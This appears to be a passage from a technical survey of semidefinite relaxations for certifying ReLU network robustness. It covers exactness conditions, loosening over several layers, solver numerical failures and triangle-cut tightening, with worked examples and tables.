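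The SDP's lower bound is the distance from x̂**e** to the region that remains. If x̂ is at least ẑ − ρ, the nearest allowed point lies on the axis. If x̂ is smaller, x̂**e** lies inside the excluded branch of the hyperboloid. When it is close to the tip, the tip is the nearest allowed point, which gives the correct answer, x = ẑ − ρ. When it is deep inside, the sides of the branch are closer than the tip, so the optimal vector is off the axis and the bound is too small. The bound is exact if and only if the projection of x̂**e** onto the allowed region lies on the hyperboloid's major axis.

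The changeover is at the tip's centre of curvature, at height ẑ − ẑ²/ρ. Zhang derives this with the S-lemma, a theorem that allows a problem with one quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint to be solved through its dual, even if the constraint is not convex.

### The one-neuron theorem

The resulting theorem is a complete characterisation. For one neuron, the SDP gives the true distance and a unique rank-one solution if and only if one of these conditions holds:

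- ρ ≥ |ẑ|
- ρ < ẑ / (1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ})

Under the first condition, the hyperboloid degenerates and the allowed region becomes a half-space, so the projection always stays on the axis. For x̂ ≥ 0 and a positive target, the second condition reduces to ρ < ẑ, and the two conditions together cover every ρ. The bound can therefore be loose only if a neuron is inactive at the original input.

With ẑ = 1, Zhang's theorem makes the relaxation loose exactly when x̂ ≤ 0 and 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1. At the lower end of this band the tip is in fact still the nearest point, so the bound is exact there too. Inside the band, the projection has a closed form. The SDP's lower bound is

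√((1 − ρ²)((1 + |x̂|)² − 1)),

while the true distance is 1 + |x̂| − ρ. For x̂ = −3 the band starts at ρ = 0.25:

| ρ | True distance | SDP lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| 0.80 | 3.20 | 2.32 |
| 0.95 | 3.05 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 3.01 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The true distance jumps down to zero at ρ = 1. An inactive neuron outputs 0, which is at distance 1 from the target, so the original input already qualifies when ρ = 1. For any smaller ρ, the input must increase from −3 to above zero. The SDP bound instead decreases continuously to zero across the band, so the relaxation is loosest just below ρ = 1.

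At ρ = 0.5, the optimal vectors are **x** = (0, 1.5) and **z** = (0.6, 0.3), where the first coordinate is along **e**. The input vector projects to 0 on **e**, where the real activation is 0, but the activation vector projects to 0.6 and lies exactly 0.5 from the target.

### The theorem for a whole layer

With several neurons, each one contributes its own hyperboloid, and the input vectors have to satisfy all of them at once. The S-lemma is exact only for a single constraint, so Zhang uses a weaker version and obtains conditions that suffice but need not be necessary. Write ẑ_min for the smallest entry of the target, and let

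κ = ‖W‖² · ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value and the second norm is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. For one hidden layer, the SDP gives the true distance and the nearest input if one of these holds:

- ρ ≥ ‖ReLU(Wx̂) − ẑ‖
- ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖_∞ < ẑ_min² / (2ρκ)

The theorem leaves out biases. Shifting the input can absorb them, at least when the rows of W are linearly independent.

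The case ρ ≥ ‖ReLU(Wx̂) − ẑ‖ is trivial. The ReLU output at the original input x̂ is already within ρ of the target ẑ, so the distance from x̂ to the nearest such input is 0, and the SDP returns that value.

The other condition is much more restrictive than it looks. The matrix WWᵀ must be invertible, which rules out any layer with more neurons than inputs. κ is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the rows of W are perpendicular and equally long, so ρ must be below a quarter of ẑ_min even in the best case. All entries of the target must therefore be positive, and every input whose output is within ρ of the target keeps every neuron active, so ReLU(Wx) equals Wx on those inputs. The true problem is then to find the nearest point of the convex set ‖Wx − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ, which an ordinary convex solver can do without relaxing the ReLU. Zhang's theorem shows that the SDP is exact in these easy cases,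 but it does not identify a hard case that the SDP solves.

The two-neuron network without biases satisfies the condition. Its weight rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so κ = 1. For x̂ = (0, 0) and the target ẑ = (1, 1), which is the network's output at (1, 0), the theorem guarantees that the SDP is exact for every ρ below ¼, and the true distance is 1 − ρ/√2. On the same network, the SDP bounds z₁ + z₂ over the box by 2.41ε, but the true maximum is 2ε. Exactness for a target therefore does not imply exactness for a margin, even with the same weights.

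### From a target to a margin

The activations that cause a misclassification fill a half-space, where the wrong-class margin is at least zero. A ball of radius ρ lies inside this half-space and touches the boundary at the boundary point nearest the origin. As ρ grows, the ball fills more of the half-space, and Zhang recovers the original adversarial problem in the limit. For any finite ρ, an input whose activations reach the ball is a real adversarial example, though perhaps not the closest one, so the true distance to the nearest such input is an upper bound on the smallest adversarial distance.

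Neither condition of the one-layer theorem holds in this limit. A correctly classified input has its activations outside the half-space and so outside the ball, which rules out the trivial case. The other condition requires the smallest entry of ẑ, the centre of the ball, to exceed 4ρ. The centre lies at distance ρ from the boundary, in the direction of the output weights. These weights usually have both signs, so some entries of ẑ become negative. Even if all the weights are positive, the smallest entry grows no faster than ρ/√m for m neurons.

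Zhang also points out that if the SDP is exact for the half-space, it is exact for the ball in the limit, but exactness for the ball does not guarantee exactness for the half-space.

### What happened on trained networks

Zhang tested the target problem on trained digit classifiers, using the hidden activations of one image as the target and another image as the starting point. For each network and number of layers, Zhang solved 1,000 instances over a range of ρ and counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

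On the first layer of a small dense network, the relaxation was most often loose at intermediate values of ρ, as the theory predicts. On the first layer of a convolutional network, the success rate reached 100%, although numerical problems lowered it for very small and very large ρ. An interior-point solver could not solve the relaxation for the convolutional network, so Zhang stored only two numbers per neuron, one for the component along **e** and one for a single perpendicular direction, and ran a local search. This is a Burer–Monteiro method, which factors the matrix P and optimises the factors directly. Local search can stop at a point that is not globally optimal, but if it stops at a local optimum where the perpendicular parts of all inputs are zero, the solution has rank one and is globally optimal.

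These results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. The dense layer has 50 neurons and 49 inputs, because Zhang shrank the images to 7 by 7 pixels. The convolutional layer has more than 2,500 neurons and 784 inputs. In both cases WWᵀ is not invertible, so only the trivial condition can apply, yet the SDP was often exact. The SDP seems to perform much better than anyone has proved when a real image attains the target.

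The experiment closest to the margin problem used "dense-1", a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on the same small images. Zhang placed the ball in the misclassification half-space as described above and varied its radius:

| ρ | Result |
|---|---|
| below 0.07 | SDP infeasible |
| 0.07 to 0.4 | exact |
| 0.4 to 60 | loose |
| 60 and above | exact |

When ρ is below 0.07, the relaxation is infeasible, so the true problem is infeasible too and no input reaches the ball. For ρ between 0.4 and 60, the input described by the first row of P was closer to the original image than the SDP's lower bound, so it could not satisfy the ball constraint. But it always caused a misclassification, so the SDP still produced working attacks even though it was loose.

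The agreement from 60 upwards is harder to interpret. Zhang describes the SDP for these large balls as generally loose but close to exact, and exactness for a ball would not imply exactness for the half-space. The experiment suggests that the SDP can come near the true adversarial distance on a small network with one hidden layer, but it does not show that the margin bound is exact.

### Enclosing the output set

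Azuma and colleagues study DeepSDP, a relaxation by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas that encloses all outputs the network can produce from a given input set. For each of several chosen directions, DeepSDP finds the smallest half-space it can prove contains every output, and the intersection of these half-spaces is a polytope. Finding each half-space means bounding a linear function of the activations over the input set. A margin is also such a function, so this problem has the same form as the margin problem. DeepSDP is the dual of an SDP with the familiar ReLU constraints and no bounds on the hidden neurons. The two have the same optimal value if both have optimal solutions and the set of optimal dual solutions is bounded.

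Azuma and colleagues count the relaxation as tight if a rank-one optimal solution exists, whether or not it is unique. They state three results for one hidden layer:

| Network | Input set | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Interval | Midpoint of the pre-activation interval is not negative |
| Any weights and biases | Euclidean ball, which they call an ellipsoid | None |
| Diagonal weights (identity in the proof) | Box | The one-neuron condition for every neuron |

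Their one-neuron proof reverses Zhang's order. It fixes the activation vector **z** and looks for the pre-activation vector nearest the midpoint of the pre-activation interval. If that midpoint is not negative, the nearest vector is **z** itself. The activation vector then lies in a ball centred on the axis, and the ball's highest point is on the axis at the interval's upper end u, which is the true largest activation. Applying this argument to each neuron separately gives the result for boxes.

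The result for Euclidean balls cannot hold as stated, though it would be by far the most useful because it covers every network with one hidden layer. One counterexample maximises the sum of the activations of three neurons without biases over two-dimensional inputs in the unit disc. The neurons' weight rows have length one and point 120° apart, so the three pre-activations add up to zero. The sum of the activations is therefore half the sum of the pre-activations' absolute values. Its largest value is 1, reached when the input equals one of the weight rows.

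In the SDP, let the two input vectors be perpendicular to **e** and to each other, each with length 1/√2. Their squared lengths sum to 1, so they satisfy the disc constraint. Every pre-activation vector then has projection 0 and length 1/√2, and by the single-neuron formula each activation can reach half that length. The total is 3/(2√2), or about 1.06, so the bound exceeds the true maximum.

The error is in the last step of the proof. For given activation vectors, the nearest input vectors are combinations of **e** and those activation vectors. Azuma and colleagues then replace each activation vector by its projection onto **e** and argue that this can only bring the inputs closer to the centre of the ball. That would follow if the coefficients stayed fixed, but they change with the activation vectors.

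DeepSDP can also include constraints that link pairs of neurons,

(zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ)) ≤ 0,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the pre-activations. Azuma and colleagues leave them out, because an exact relaxation stays exact when it gains valid constraints. They do not rescue the three-neuron example. There, the difference of any two activation vectors is half the difference of their pre-activation vectors, which satisfies the extra constraints.

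The SDP bound is exact for some networks over a Euclidean ball. If the inputs of the two-neuron network lie in a disc of radius r instead of a box, the squared lengths of the two pre-activation vectors add up to at most 2r². Half the sum of their lengths is then at most r, and the SDP bound is 2r, which the network attains at the input (r, 0). This network therefore has no gap over a disc, but a network with three neurons can have one.

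### Measuring the distance from rank one

When the solution does not have rank one, it is useful to know how far off it is. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from a necessary condition. If P has rank one, the squared lengths of the input vectors must add up to the sum of their squared projections, and the same must hold for the activation vectors. They keep the condition on the inputs and define the rank-1 gap as the amount by which it fails:

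g(P) = Σⱼ (P[xⱼ²] − P[xⱼ]²).

Each term is the squared length of the part of **xⱼ** perpendicular to **e**. The gap g(P) is never negative, and it is zero if P has rank one. For a ReLU network, the converse also holds by Zhang's argument about collinear inputs, so P has rank one exactly when g(P) = 0.

The gap also limits the error of the bound. For neuron i with weight row wᵢ, the perpendicular part of the pre-activation vector has length at most ‖wᵢ‖√g. By the single-neuron formula, the activation then exceeds the real one by at most half that length. The SDP bound is therefore above the real margin at the solution's own input by at most

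½√g · Σ cᵢ‖wᵢ‖,

where the sum runs over the neurons with a positive output weight cᵢ. The two-neuron network without biases has g = ε² at its optimum. This limit allows an error of 1.41ε, while the actual error is 0.41ε.

The bound can be exact even when the gap is positive. In the example with a bias of −ε, the interior-point solution averages two optimal inputs, so it also has g = ε², but its bound is exact.

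Zhang's dense-1 experiment compared the square of the SDP's lower bound with the squared distance from the original image to the input in the first row of P. The first equals the second plus this same gap, g.

Anderson and colleagues use the gap to decide how to split the input box into smaller boxes. The largest of the SDP bounds on the parts is valid for the whole box and never looser than the bound without splitting. The gap is at most ¼Σ(uⱼ − lⱼ)², where l and u are the input bounds. If we split the box along a single coordinate into a given number of parts, equal widths minimize this limit because it depends on the widest part.

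On the two-neuron network, the limit on the gap is 2ε², and halving the range of either input reduces it to 1.25ε². Splitting the range of x₂ lowers the SDP bound from 2.41ε to about 2.19ε, but splitting the range of x₁ leaves it at 2.41ε, because the optimal **x₁** already lies along **e**, at an end of its range. Because the limit on the gap is the same for both splits, Anderson and colleagues choose the coordinate by a separate bound on the worst-case relaxation error.

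Splitting can also make the triangle LP exact for one hidden layer. Anderson and colleagues cut the input set where each neuron switches on or off, so that every neuron is stable on every part. With m neurons, this can take 2ᵐ linear programs. Uniform cuts for the SDP also lead to exponential growth in the number of parts. For an image with 784 inputs of equal range, halving one range lowers the upper bound on the gap by about 0.1%, and halving all of them would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

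## Why the bound loosens over several layers

The exactness theorems of Zhang and of Azuma and colleagues cover one hidden layer. A second layer takes the activation vectors of the first layer as its inputs. If those vectors have already left the line through **e**, the next layer can add to the error. The smallest network that shows this applies the ReLU twice:

y = ReLU(x) and z = ReLU(y), with x between −1 and 1.

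Since y is never negative, the second ReLU changes nothing and z equals ReLU(x). The SDP bound changes all the same.

### Two ReLUs in a row

At x = 0 the output is 0, but the LP's first chord allows y up to ½(x + 1) = ½. The second neuron is always active, so the LP sets z = y, and z can also reach ½.

In the SDP, an input entry of 0 means that **x** is perpendicular to **e**, and the input bounds allow **x** to have length 1. The product constraint makes **y** perpendicular to **y** − **x**, so **y** is the projection of **x** onto some direction. Projecting a vector onto a direction at angle δ to it multiplies its length by cos δ. With one ReLU, there are two projections, first from **x** to **y** and then from **y** onto **e**. Their angles add up to 90°, and the output is largest when both are 45°, which gives cos² 45° = ½, the same as the LP bound.

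With two ReLUs the vector turns twice before it projects onto **e**. Three turns of 30° lose less length than two of 45°, and the SDP allows

z = cos³ 30° = 3√3/8 ≈ 0.65.

Bounds on the hidden activation tighten the relaxation a little. The bounds 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 require ‖**y**‖² ≤ y. After a first turn of δ, the length of **y** is cos δ and its projection is at most cos δ · sin δ, so δ must be at least 45°. Splitting the remaining 45° into two equal turns gives a limit of cos 45° · cos² 22.5° = (1 + √2)/4, or about 0.60.

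The same argument works for any number of ReLUs in a row. With k of them, the SDP allows cosᵏ⁺¹(90°/(k + 1)) without hidden bounds and cos 45° · cosᵏ(45°/k) with them. The largest outputs at x = 0 are:

| ReLUs in a row | True output | LP | SDP, no hidden bounds | SDP, hidden bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
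| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| limit | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In the limit without hidden bounds, the vector turns from **x** to **e** in tiny steps and loses no length. An input entry of 0 then produces an output of 1, the network's largest output on the interval.

This affects margins too. The margin z − ½x has a true maximum of ½, attained at x = −1 and x = 1. The LP is exact because it keeps z at or below ½(x + 1). The SDP with one ReLU is also exact because the interval is symmetric. With two ReLUs, the SDP's maximum rises to 1/√2, or about 0.71, and adding hidden bounds lowers it only to 0.625. The guarantee that the SDP is at least as tight as the LP on symmetric intervals therefore fails at the second layer.

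The second neuron is stable, so a verifier would substitute it out before building the SDP, which would restore the value ½. But the loss also occurs when the neuron is unstable. If the second neuron has a bias of −½, its pre-activation runs from −½ to ½ and preprocessing cannot remove it. At x = 0, the LP then allows an output of 0.25, and the SDP without hidden bounds allows about 0.36. In this case, hidden bounds bring the SDP down to 0.25 because the second interval is symmetric too.

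### The hyperboloid in the second layer

Zhang explains the same effect in the target problem, which asks for the nearest input whose output lies within ρ of a target ẑ. With one ReLU, the activation vector has to lie in the ball of radius ρ around ẑ**e**. With two, that condition applies to the output vector **z**, and eliminating **z** leaves a condition on the hidden vector:

‖**y** − 2ẑ**e**‖ − ‖**y**‖ ≤ 2ρ.

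This is the hyperboloid that constrained the input vector in the one-neuron problem. Adding a second layer moves it up one layer, where it replaces a convex ball with a non-convex region.

Suppose the starting input x̂ is negative and 0 < ρ < ẑ. If the hidden vector **y** makes an angle θ with **e**, the nearest input vector that can produce it lies at distance ‖**y**‖ + |x̂| cos θ from x̂**e**. Tilting **y** away from **e** lowers the second term. In the ball, a tilted vector soon has to be longer, which cancels this reduction. Along the hyperboloid, the length grows more slowly, by a factor of ρ/(ẑ + ρ) for small angles, so tilting often shortens the distance.

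Minimising the distance in both cases shows that a second layer narrows the range of x̂ for which the SDP is exact. With one ReLU, the SDP is exact when |x̂| is below ẑ(ẑ − ρ)/ρ, which is Zhang's one-neuron condition in another form. With two, |x̂| may be at most ẑ(ẑ − ρ)/(ẑ + ρ). For ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the limit falls from 9 to about 0.82. With two layers, the SDP is therefore exact only for starting inputs close to the switching point.

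For ẑ = 1 and x̂ = −3, the SDP's lower bounds on the distance are as follows (a larger bound is tighter here):

| ρ | True distance | SDP, one ReLU | SDP, two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.60 |
| 0.50 | 3.50 | 3.35 | 1.50 |
| 0.80 | 3.20 | 2.32 | 0.45 |

The SDP remains exact at any depth in one case. If the output at the starting input is already within ρ of the target, the true distance and the SDP value are both 0.

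### Rank-one solutions by number of layers

Zhang's experiments on trained digit classifiers are consistent with this. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a dense layer of 100 neurons. Zhang truncated it after the first, second or third layer and solved 1,000 instances of the target problem in each setting. The success rate for finding a rank-one solution reached 100% with one layer but was 0% with two or more.

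Zhang's local search for this network can miss a rank-one solution that exists, so it may have caused some of the failures. But Zhang reports that the search consistently succeeded whenever the relaxation was exact. The same pattern appeared in a network of three dense layers, small enough for an interior-point solver, where the relaxation was generally loose over several layers until ρ was large enough for the trivial case.

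A rank test is pass or fail and does not measure the error. A solution can fail it even when the bound is tight enough to certify an image. The experiment also used the SDP without activation bounds, which is its loosest form.

### The missing upper limit

In an actual solution, the block of P that holds the products of the inputs and activations equals **vv**ᵀ, where **v** is the column of their values. The relaxation requires P to be positive semidefinite, which keeps the block at or above **vv**ᵀ, but drops the constraint that would keep it at or below **vv**ᵀ. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, identify the dropped constraint as the source of the relaxation gap. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, give the same explanation and add that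 P may therefore not be sufficiently bounded.

For a single quantity x, the semidefinite relaxation replaces the equality P[x²] = P[x]² with P[x²] ≥ P[x]², so a Gram vector is at least as long as its projection onto **e**. The reverse inequality, P[x²] ≤ P[x]², would make the two lengths equal, so every vector would lie on the line through **e**. No convex program can include this inequality, because the region under the parabola y = x² is not convex.

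The activation bounds are the best convex substitute. The constraint P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu is the straight line that meets the parabola at l and u, and no lower line stays above the parabola between them. It limits the squared length of the part of **x** perpendicular to **e** to

(u − P[x])(P[x] − l),

which is at most ¼(u − l)². Narrow bounds therefore keep the vectors close to **e**. Without bounds on a hidden layer, only the product constraint limits an activation vector, and it allows the vector to be as long as the pre-activation vector.

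Ma and Sojoudi measured how far the solutions drift from rank one as depth grows. They used classifiers for the Iris dataset, which describes flowers by four measurements, and summed the squared perpendicular parts over all inputs and neurons:

| Hidden layers | Perturbation | Certified by the SDP | Summed squared perpendicular parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 100% | less than 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0% | 31 |
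| 15 | 0.075 | 0% | about 500 |

The sum has more terms in a deeper network and also depends on the size of the activations, so part of its growth is unrelated to tightness. The share of inputs certified is better evidence. Ma and Sojoudi showed that most of the inputs the SDP failed to certify were robust. They added cuts that approximate the missing inequality with several shorter lines, and then certified 80% of the inputs at ten layers and all of them at fifteen. The summed perpendicular parts at fifteen layers were still about 70 after the cuts, so the vectors can be far from the line through **e** even when the bound is good enough to certify the inputs.

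In the same paper, Ma and Sojoudi write that the SDP's improvement over LP-based methods grows with the number of hidden layers. This cannot hold for every network, because in the chain of ReLUs the LP bound stays at 0.5 while the SDP bound moves away from that value.

### What bounds on the hidden layers prevent

The loosening caused by inactive neurons is most obvious when the hidden layers have no bounds. For an input x between −4 and −2, the true output of one ReLU is 0, while the SDP allows at most 1/12. After a second ReLU, the true output is still 0, but the SDP allows ½.

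The vectors behind this are simple. Let **f** be a unit vector perpendicular to **e**, and set

**x** = −3**e** + **f**, **y** = **f**, **z** = ½(**e** + **f**).

The hidden entry P[y] is correctly 0, but the vector **y** has length 1, so the relaxation handles it at the second neuron like an unknown quantity between −1 and 1. A neuron that is always off therefore passes an error to the next layer, and the error is larger there than in the neuron's own output. An upper limit of 0 on the hidden activation forces **y** to have length 0, which makes z 0 as well.

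With bounds on the hidden layers from interval arithmetic, the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues left 18% of the test images uncertified at ε = 0.1 on their network with three hidden layers. Without those bounds, it left more than 90% of the inputs uncertified. The second figure must refer to the same network, because their other two networks have a single hidden layer, where the SDP uses bounds only on the input and there are no hidden bounds to remove.

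Bounds from a fast method such as interval arithmetic help less in later layers. Suppose each neuron has 50 weights of +1 and 50 of −1, and all activations in a layer lie between 0 and u. Interval arithmetic then bounds the next layer's activations between 0 and 50u. After a few such layers, the limit on the perpendicular parts is too loose to matter.

### When the solver runs out of interior points

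A second problem with depth is computational. An interior-point solver moves through positive definite matrices, whose eigenvalues are all above zero, and stops when the objective values of the SDP and its dual agree. The two optimal values must be equal if both problems have strictly feasible points, meaning positive definite matrices that satisfy all the constraints. If either problem lacks such a point, a gap may remain at the optimum, and small rounding errors can lead to wrong answers.

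*A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives the smallest example of this failure. If a positive semidefinite 2-by-2 matrix has 0 as its lower right entry, its off-diagonal entries must also be 0, so it cannot be positive definite. Facial reduction fixes this by considering only matrices whose second row and column are zero, where the remaining entry can be positive. Deleting a neuron known to be inactive does the same to P.

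Ueda and colleagues use the term "interior-point vanishing" for the loss of strictly feasible points in deep networks. To measure it, they maximized the smallest eigenvalue of P over all feasible P. A positive maximum means that a strictly feasible point exists. They tested 50 instances for each depth and dataset, using networks with 20 neurons per layer, images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, and a solver with 512-bit arithmetic.

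On MNIST, the value fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to about 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it fell from about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁹. Every two extra layers made the value roughly 10 to 30 times smaller. With ten layers, even this solver finished on only 18% and 26% of the instances, and with sixteen layers it finished on none. The values it returned for ten or more layers were slightly negative, which Ueda and colleagues attribute to numerical error. They cannot tell whether the true value is zero or extremely small, but the distinction matters little for a solver with ordinary precision.

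One of the two explanations Ueda and colleagues offer is that fast methods cannot find every inactive neuron. A single inactive neuron left in the SDP, with an upper bound of zero, rules out strictly feasible points, and deeper networks have more neurons that these methods can miss.

Their other explanation concerns neurons with small weights. By following the squared lengths of the vectors from layer to layer, they prove that the smallest eigenvalue of P is at most

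(1 + Tᵢ) · ‖w‖²

for every neuron, where w contains the neuron's weights and bias, and Tᵢ is a limit on the summed squared lengths in the layer below. One neuron with a short w therefore keeps the smallest eigenvalue near zero.

This second explanation is weaker than it looks. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one row and one column of P by a positive number, which keeps a positive definite matrix positive definite. Small weights can therefore make the eigenvalue tiny, but they cannot remove all the strictly feasible points. Among other remedies, Ueda and colleagues tried rescaling the weights to avoid short rows, and it did not help.

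### Which constraints are to blame

To find the cause, Ueda and colleagues removed constraints and measured the eigenvalue again. They single out the product equation of the ReLU and the bounds on the hidden layers, but the measurements only partly support this. With eight layers, the eigenvalue was 3.5 to 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the full SDP, depending on the dataset. Removing the product equation hardly changed it (3.8 × 10⁻⁹), while removing the hidden bounds raised it to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. In both cases, it still fell as layers were added.

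They also checked four networks with 100 neurons per layer from earlier verification papers and concluded that the problem occurs in all of them. The evidence is thin because they solved only one instance per network, in ordinary precision. Two of the three two-layer networks gave positive values, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. These are larger than the MNIST average for the small two-layer networks, on which the solver had almost no trouble. The nine-layer network gave −1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which fits their account better.

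### Remedies and their cost

Ueda and colleagues then tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images, with 50 instances at each of seven depths. They counted an instance as solved if the SDP and its dual agreed to within 10⁻⁶. Up to six layers, nearly every method solved everything. The table shows the deeper networks for the basic SDP, the layer-by-layer SDP of Batten and colleagues, and the two remedies that worked:

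| Layers | Basic SDP | Layer-by-layer SDP | Product equation loosened by 0.01 | Hidden bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Across all depths, the basic SDP failed on 41% of the instances, and removing the hidden bounds fixed 88% of those failures. The layer-by-layer SDP, which has additional linear constraints, failed earlier than the basic one. Ueda and colleagues argue that valid but unnecessary constraints can cut away the interior points a solver needs.

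The other three remedies solved at most 8% of the ten-layer instances. Two of them rescaled the problem, one through the matrix P and one through the network's weights. The third loosened the ReLU on negative pre-activations, letting the output lie anywhere between zero and a line of slope 0.01. Ueda and colleagues did not try facial reduction beyond deleting inactive neurons, because it requires solving further SDPs, which may themselves be unstable. They also did not test first-order solvers, which use only gradients, but they expect these to have even more trouble.

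The choice of interior-point solver also matters. Ueda and colleagues avoided MOSEK, the commercial solver used by Zhang and by Raghunathan and colleagues, because they had seen it accept solutions that slightly violated the equality constraints. When a solver reports success on a deep network, it may therefore have solved a slightly different problem.

Both successful remedies loosen the relaxation. Loosening the product equation weakened the computed bounds by a relatively large amount, while removing the hidden bounds weakened them only a little on average. But Ueda and colleagues could compare the computed bounds only on instances that every method solved. The layer-by-layer SDP solved one of the 50 ten-layer instances and none of the deeper ones, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the depths where the remedy is needed. In the chain of ten ReLUs, removing the hidden bounds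 raises the allowed output at x = 0 from 0.69 to 0.89.

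## Adding linear cuts to the semidefinite relaxation

Whenever the basic SDP gives a worse bound than the LP, it does so because it lacks the chord, the upper edge of the triangle. A verifier can add the chord to the SDP, as well as other linear inequalities that hold for every real input and its activations but not for every matrix that the SDP allows. Such an inequality is usually called a cut, because it cuts off part of the relaxation's feasible set.

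### The triangle cut

Take a neuron with pre-activation s between l and u and activation z. Batten and colleagues add the constraint

P[z] ≤ k(P[s] − l) + max(l, 0), with k = (max(u, 0) − max(l, 0))/(u − l).

Here P[s] is the weighted sum of the first-row entries for the layer below, plus the bias. For an unstable neuron, the constraint is the chord. It becomes P[z] ≤ P[s] for an active neuron, where k = 1, and P[z] ≤ 0 for an inactive one, where k = 0.

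With this cut, the SDP bound is at least as tight as the bounds from the basic SDP and the triangle LP, provided all three use the same activation bounds. It is at least as tight as the basic SDP's because an extra constraint can only remove matrices from the feasible set. For the LP, consider the first row of any matrix that satisfies the SDP with the cut. This row satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and the cut, which are the three sides of the triangle. It also satisfies the input limits, because the quadratic bounds and positive semidefiniteness together imply them. The row is therefore a feasible point of the LP with the same margin, so the SDP's maximum cannot exceed the LP's.

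Some versions of the LP also include the limits l ≤ s ≤ u, which the triangle already implies for an unstable neuron. Combining z ≥ 0 with the chord gives s ≥ l, and combining z ≥ s with the chord gives s ≤ u.

The new bound can be smaller than both old bounds. The table uses the earlier two-neuron network, whose neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + b) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + b). The third row is for two copies of this network with separate inputs, whose margins are added. All values are in multiples of ε.

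| Network | True maximum | LP | Basic SDP | SDP with triangle cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| b = −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both copies together | 2 | 3 | 2.91 | 2.41 |
| b = −1.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

In the third row, the SDP is better for the unstable pair and the chord is better for the inactive pair, and the combined relaxation benefits from both. The last row shows a small gain of the same kind within a single pair.

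### Stable neurons after the cut

The cut restores the correct value of every stable neuron in the first row of P. In the earlier network with two identical active neurons and a true margin of −0.1, the basic SDP gave a bound of +0.025. The cut forces both activations to equal the input, which tightens the bound to −0.1.

Batten and colleagues also use the cut to delete inactive neurons without changing the bound, because the cut sets P[z] to zero. That alone is not quite enough, since a vector with zero projection can still have positive length and pass an error to the next layer. In the earlier layers, the activation bounds force the length to zero as well. The last hidden layer has no such bound, but no later layer uses the vector, so deleting the neuron is still safe. After deleting the inactive neurons, they split P into one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. This leaves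 the bound unchanged if neighbouring matrices agree on all the entries they share.

Active neurons keep some slack. The cut makes the projections of **z** and **s** equal, but not the vectors themselves. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1, two first-layer neurons both compute ReLU(x + 1), and a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(y₁ − y₂) from their activations. The output is always 0. The SDP with triangle cuts nevertheless allows the following vectors, where **f** is a unit vector perpendicular to **e**:

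**x** = **f**, **y₁** = **e** + **f**, **y₂** = **e**, **z** = ½(**e** + **f**).

Both hidden activations have the correct projection, 1, but their vectors differ by **f**, and the output reaches ½. If a verifier substitutes x + 1 for both neurons before it builds the SDP, the two vectors are identical and the bound is 0. Substitution is therefore stronger than the cut for active neurons, at least when one matrix contains all the products.

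### What the chord removes

Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, explain the effect of the cut by writing P as a sum of rank-one matrices. One can read this sum as a weighted average of several network states, and the SDP's constraints apply to the average, not to each state.

Consider the inactive neuron with l = −4 and u = 0. At an input of −1, the basic SDP allows an activation of ½. That solution is an average of two states:

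- input −2 and activation 0, with weight ¾
- input 2 and activation 2, with weight ¼

Both states satisfy the ReLU exactly. The average input is −1 and the average activation is ½. However, one state has an input of 2, which lies outside the permitted interval. The quadratic bound does not exclude this state because it limits only the average of x², which is 4, the largest value allowed when the average input is −1.

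The chord holds for every average of states that satisfy the ReLU constraint and lie between l and u. The cut therefore removes only averages that include at least one state violating these conditions, even though the SDP cannot constrain the states one by one.

### The chord as a product

The chord also follows from multiplying two other inequalities. For an unstable neuron, let v = z − s. For a real input, v is the size of the negative part of the pre-activation, max(−s, 0), so it lies between 0 and −l. The activation z lies between 0 and u, and the ReLU's product constraint is zv = 0. Neither u − z nor −l − v can be negative, so

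(u − z)(−l − v) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives −ul − uv + lz + zv ≥ 0. The last term is zero. Replacing v by z − s leaves

u(s − l) − (u − l)z ≥ 0,

which is the chord. All the quadratic terms have disappeared, so the result is a constraint on the first row alone.

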